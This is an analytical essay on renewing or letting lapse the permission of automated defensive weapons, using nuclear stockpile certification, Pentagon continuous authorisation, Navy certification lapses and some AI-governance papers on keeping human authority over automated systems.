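Quarterly checks that have become routine are slightly worse than ordinary yearly ones, even though the force carries out four times as many. With one new fault every three years, about 11 of every 12 quarterly checks would find nothing even if every check were perfect, so the people doing them would come to expect nothing and treat the checks as routine. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), a design for AI agents that repeat the same tasks, calls moving people from catching errors to authorising changes "a bet" and adds that research on complacent operators shows this can fail.

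The formula also overstates the benefit of renewal, because it treats each check as an independent attempt. A test that missed a fault in March will probably miss it in June for the same reason. Suppose a yearly test always finds half of all faults and can never find the other half. The average d is still 0.5, but the detectable faults last six months on average, and the undetectable ones remain until they cause a loss. Passing the test is little evidence that the undetectable faults are absent and, by the earlier arithmetic on clean trials, passing a short test is little evidence that the detectable ones are absent either.

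Changing the test from one check to the next helps. Suppose each quarterly check covers four kinds of fault superficially, with a d of 0.15 for each. If testers instead spent each quarterly check on one kind and found 60% of its faults, they would check each kind only once a year, but the average fault would last 14 months instead of 18.5.

### A yearly deadline for nuclear weapons

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. Three years later, President Bill Clinton ordered a yearly assessment of whether the weapons were still safe and reliable without testing, and Congress later required this by law. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007) describes the process. The directors of three weapons laboratories and the head of U.S. Strategic Command each assess every type of weapon and say whether it needs an explosive test. Their reports must reach the president unaltered. Red teams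 from the three laboratories challenge the findings but have no budget for their own experiments.

Much of the evidence comes from engineers who take randomly chosen weapons apart and test them. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Safe, Secure, Reliable Nuclear Weapons*, Sandia National Laboratories tests about 13 weapons from each family every year. The aim is 90% confidence of finding, within two years, any defect that affects 10% of the stockpile.

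If testing always exposes the defect in a weapon that has it, a year's 13 tests have a 75% chance of finding a defect present in 10% of the weapons (1 − 0.9¹³). If the 13 tests are treated as one yearly check, the defect has an average life of about ten months. For a defect in only 1% of the weapons, the chance of detection, d, falls to 0.12 and the average life rises to more than seven years. Such sampling would also suit faults that affect only some copies of a gun, such as a corroded antenna. A software fault is present in every copy, so testing 13 guns in the same way reveals no more about it than testing one.

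The testing has found faults. Between 1958 and 1996, the Department of Energy tested about 14,000 weapons and recorded about 2,400 findings, 370 of which it classed as actionable. But a yearly report did not guarantee that the planned tests had been done. *Follow-up Audit on Stockpile Surveillance Testing* (2006), by the department's Office of Inspector General, found that in September 2005 laboratory tests were behind schedule for seven of nine weapon systems, and flight tests for six. For one warhead, the W62, the department had completed 13 of 36 planned laboratory tests. If the sampling plan's 13 tests were cut by a similar proportion, to about five, a defect affecting 10% of the weapons would last 23 months on average instead of ten.

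Even so, the laboratory directors have completed the certification every year since 1996, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). The deadline reliably produced a report, but not all of the planned evidence. However, GAO notes that the laboratories' technical reports described any backlog and its effects. That gave senior officials a chance to ask for more testing.

Another expiry date made the backlog worse. Engineers need a valid safety study before they may take a weapon apart. The Inspector General found that they could not test some weapons in fiscal year 2000 because officials had let these studies expire. Those weapons stayed in the stockpile. A force that adopts renewal has to make sure that an expired document restricts the weapon rather than its inspection.

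Faults also take time to correct after they are found. According to the same audit office, confirming that a defect needed investigation sometimes took more than 300 working days, against a limit of 45. If repair takes a year after discovery, moving from yearly to quarterly checks at d = 0.5 cuts the time to discovery by three quarters, but it cuts the total time to discover and repair the fault by only 45%, from 30 months to 16.5.

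### From fixed terms to continuous monitoring

The Pentagon has been moving away from fixed renewal dates for its computer systems. Officials approve these systems through an Authorization to Operate, which traditionally ran for a fixed term. Carroll (2026) reports in *Outpaced* that critics call the process ineffective, slow and duplicative. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense*, people often treated an authorisation as an endpoint under the old framework. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a replacement based on constant automated monitoring. The Dallas Express reported that officials blamed static checklists and periodic assessments for leaving networks vulnerable and slowing the delivery of new systems.

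The formula overstates the benefit of very frequent checks. By the formula, an hourly scan with a d of only 0.15 would find the average fault in about six hours, but a scan that misses a flaw once will usually miss it every hour afterwards. Monitoring can quickly find the problems its designers thought to measure but may never find others. The public case for the change mostly concerns delay and paperwork, so it gives little idea of how many flaws the old reviews missed or whether the new monitoring finds more.

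The change also reversed what happens if nobody acts. Under a fixed term, the system loses its authorisation. In the Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, continuous monitoring supports a continuous authorisation and a watch officer decides whether to disconnect a high-risk system, so someone has to act to refuse permission. *ARC* proposes combining continuous monitoring with automatic expiry, so that permission lapses when current performance data no longer support it. Designers would then have to decide whether missing data also end the permission, since otherwise a unit could keep its approval by failing to collect any.

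An air defence unit could copy part of the Pentagon's approach, because friendly aircraft pass every day. The earlier comparison of a battery's labels with the logs of 300 friendly flights had about an 80% chance of detecting a tripled error rate. If the unit repeated it monthly, such a fault would go undetected for about three weeks on average. Missile attacks are much rarer, so the unit would learn little from the same monitoring about whether the battery could still recognise a missile.

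### Refusing by doing nothing

An official who wants to withdraw a weapon normally has to gather evidence, persuade colleagues and accept the blame if an attack follows. If permission lapses by default, most of that work falls on the people who want to keep the weapon. Aviation has a similar rule for software tools used in certification. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), the applicant has to prove that a change does not require requalifying the tool. The paper contrasts this with documents for governing AI, which stay valid indefinitely by default.

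The nuclear assessment has no such default. Officials told GAO that a warhead stays certified until someone decertifies or retires it, and that the assessment is not a yearly recertification. A bad report would therefore not end a warhead's certification unless someone acted on it.

A default lapse also has no effect if people can ignore it. U.S. Navy crews' certifications for different kinds of warfare expire, but cruisers and destroyers based in Japan continued to operate with expired ones. By June 2017, 37% of their crews' certifications had expired, more than five times the share in May 2015 (GAO, 2017). More than two-thirds of the expired certifications had been out of date for at least five months, according to Navy Times' *New evidence of dismal readiness among Navy's Japan-based ships* (2017).

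That summer two of these destroyers, USS *Fitzgerald* and USS *John S. McCain*, collided with commercial ships, and 17 sailors died. Gant News reported that *Fitzgerald* had 15 of 22 certifications expired and *McCain* seven. The lapses did not necessarily cause the collisions, since *McCain*'s two longest-expired certifications, for cruise missiles and surface fire support, had little to do with avoiding other ships. But they do show that a certification can stay expired for more than two years without anyone being forced to recheck the ship. KJRH's *Concerns raised over safety of US Navy's Pacific Fleet* reported that the most common reason for the lapses was the ships' operating schedule, in which GAO had found no dedicated training periods.

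### When refusal stops being a real option

Even an official with clear authority to refuse renewal may have no acceptable alternative. Suppose attacks on an undefended base would kill ten people a year on average. An automatic gun prevents 80% of those deaths, but a newly discovered fault in the gun is expected to kill three people a year.

| What the base can use if the gun is off | Deaths it prevents | Extra deaths from attacks if the official refuses | Deaths from the fault avoided | Better choice |
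|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 8 | 3 | Renew |
| An older gun or well-practised manual fire, 60% effective | 6 | 2 | 3 | Refuse |
| Manual fire by crews out of practice, 40% effective | 4 | 4 | 3 | Renew |

The fault is equally dangerous in every row. Whether the official can safely refuse renewal depends on the alternative, which the force must maintain long before the renewal date. In the last row, the longer crews rely on the automatic mode, the less practice they get without it and the harder it becomes to turn off. A force can slow this by requiring a drill in the fallback mode at every renewal, which also tests whether the next refusal would be possible.

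Writers on AI have described the same dependence. Blycha and colleagues cite Kolt's observation that stopping an AI agent may be costly or impractical in a high-stakes setting. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that people keep their authority only if they can reject a model's output without disrupting the wider work. By the same reasoning, people keep their authority over a defensive gun only if they can reject it without leaving the base defenceless.

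The nuclear stockpile shows both the dependence and a partial remedy. GAO's *Technical Exceptions and Limitations Do Not Constrain DOD's Planning and Operations* (2023) reports that the stockpile's release papers listed 90 exceptions and limitations in March 2023. An exception is a failure to meet a military requirement, and 30 of the exceptions concerned safety. Officials judged that none was serious enough to remove a weapon from the stockpile, and they may well have been right. But one safety exception, for an unlikely combination of abnormal conditions, applied to every weapon, so a rule that switched off any weapon with an unmet requirement would have disarmed the whole force at once.

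The officials could work around some defects because the stockpile contains several types of weapon that can support one another in war plans. They expected this flexibility to decline as the weapons age. A navy whose ships all carry the same gun with the same software is less able to refuse that gun than a navy with two designs.

A known expiry date also helps an enemy. If a gun is off for one random day a year, an enemy who knows the date can wait for it, while one who doesn't has a one in 365 chance of attacking on that day. Secret and staggered dates reduce this danger, but mistakes will still cause some lapses. If a force has 50 guns, renews each one quarterly and misses 2% of the deadlines, it will have four accidental shutdowns a year, compared with one under yearly renewal.

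### What renewal cannot change

Renewal does not give the operator more time to decide during an engagement. After a Phalanx passes its review, the operator in the earlier illustration still has too little time to stop it from firing at an object approaching at 850 m/s.

Reviewers can change the conditions of the next engagement, for example by requiring a clearer display or narrowing the range of targets the gun may attack without approval. People therefore regain the power to correct the system only between engagements, and only for faults that somebody has found.

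In heavy fighting, scheduled renewal is too slow even for that. Under thorough quarterly checks, a fault lasts 4.5 months on average. In that time, the battery in the earlier example, which makes one mistake every five days, would make about 27 mistakes. A loss would probably expose the fault much sooner, and the commander's ability to change the settings within an hour would matter far more than the next renewal date. Renewal is more useful for a weapon that rarely fires, because its faults could otherwise remain hidden until the first real attack.

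### What happens on the expiry date

A renewal rule must specify what the weapon may do if nobody has renewed its permission in time.

| Rule | What happens at expiry | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse to off | The weapon may not fire | Nobody can ignore the deadline | The force is undefended, perhaps on a date the enemy knows |
| Lapse to a narrower mode | The weapon keeps only its safest permissions | The force can afford to let the deadline pass | The fault may lie in the part that stays on |
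| Extension by waiver | The weapon keeps full permission for a further period | The defence continues during a crisis | Waivers become routine |

Switching a weapon off when its authorization expires suits weapons that a force can do without for a while, such as a drone that hunts targets far from anything the force defends. For a ship's last-resort gun, the threat to refuse renewal is hard to believe, because an official who knows that a lapse would leave the crew defenceless will approve almost any renewal the day before the deadline.

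A narrower mode avoids that choice. When its permission expires, the gun in the flickering-link example could keep firing automatically only at objects faster than 250 m/s, and only if no friendly jets are in the area. An operator would have to approve all other shots. As with permission lost through degraded sensing, only fresh evidence should restore the gun's full permission. *Making Agents More Consistent* uses a similar asymmetry for AI agents, which can become less autonomous without authorisation but need a person to approve each increase in autonomy.

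The permissions that remain must suit each weapon. Patriot's automatic mode against ballistic missiles contributed to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, so semi-automatic mode would be a more sensible narrower mode for Patriot, at least where friendly jets are flying. Even the gun's limit of 250 m/s offers no protection if the fault is in how the radar measures speed. The crew must also be able to handle the extra work, which the operator facing ten drones in the earlier example could not.

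The Pentagon already manages many nuclear exceptions by restricting how people handle the weapons. GAO describes changes to storage, special equipment for transport and safety rules for maintenance crews. These measures let the force keep a defective weapon while limiting the situations in which the defect matters.

Waivers are sometimes necessary, because a review can fall due during a raid, but they quickly undo the benefit of a schedule. If officials waive half of all yearly checks at random, the chance of finding a fault on each scheduled date falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the average fault lasts 42 months instead of 18. Among the Japan-based ships, maintenance waivers rose alongside the lapsed certifications, according to USNI News' *Readiness of U.S. Ships in Japan Focus of USS John S. McCain* (2017).

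A waiver does less harm if it is short, if someone outside the unit has to sign it, and if the weapon moves to a narrower mode in the meantime. That person should also have to name the missing test and the date it will take place. If a second waiver is as easy to get as the first, the weapon has, in practice, permanent permission to operate.

### Fixed dates and triggering events

A force can also order a check whenever something important changes. For the aviation tools mentioned above, any change that affects how a tool's results support certification triggers a check. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes that regulators be able to suspend a high-risk AI system's certificate after a serious incident, the discovery of faulty evidence, a change beyond the system's approved scope, or a change in the regulator's own thresholds.

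Checks triggered by events find faults sooner than scheduled checks when people recognise the event. Suppose that 60% of faults follow an event on the list, such as a software update, and that a check a week later finds half of them. The force then finds 30% of all faults within about a week. If yearly checks with a d of 0.5 cover the rest, the average life of a fault falls from 18 months to just under 13. Without the yearly checks, the other 70% would remain until they caused harm or someone noticed them by chance.

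The list of events can easily be incomplete. For example, a new helicopter route past a base might not count as any of the four events above until the gun had fired at a helicopter. Somebody also has to report the event. On *Gettysburg*, the data link deteriorated for weeks without anyone reducing the ship's permission to fire. A fixed renewal date is cruder, but it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change.

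The dates need not be evenly spaced. Jill Hruby, a former director of Sandia, says in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's account that engineers find most defects early in a weapon's life, from production errors, and late, from wear. For a gun, this suggests frequent checks after a new software version, longer intervals once that version has a good record, and shorter ones again as the hardware ages. Where faults depend on use, as at Dhahran, the limit has to be set in running hours or engagements.

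The nuclear scheme uses both scheduled reviews and reviews triggered by events. According to GAO, the laboratories reissue a weapon's release papers when they find a new exception or when the Pentagon changes its requirements. If a problem needed an explosive test, officials would tell the president and Congress at once rather than wait for the yearly cycle, which takes about 14 months from start to finish, much too long for an urgent warning.

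The yearly judgement still gives people a recent assessment to cite when someone proposes a major change. In October 2025 President Trump called for new nuclear tests, a few weeks after the latest certification. Admiral Richard Correll, his nominee to head U.S. nuclear forces, later told senators that he supported that certification and saw no need for warhead tests (Navy Times, *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*, 2026).
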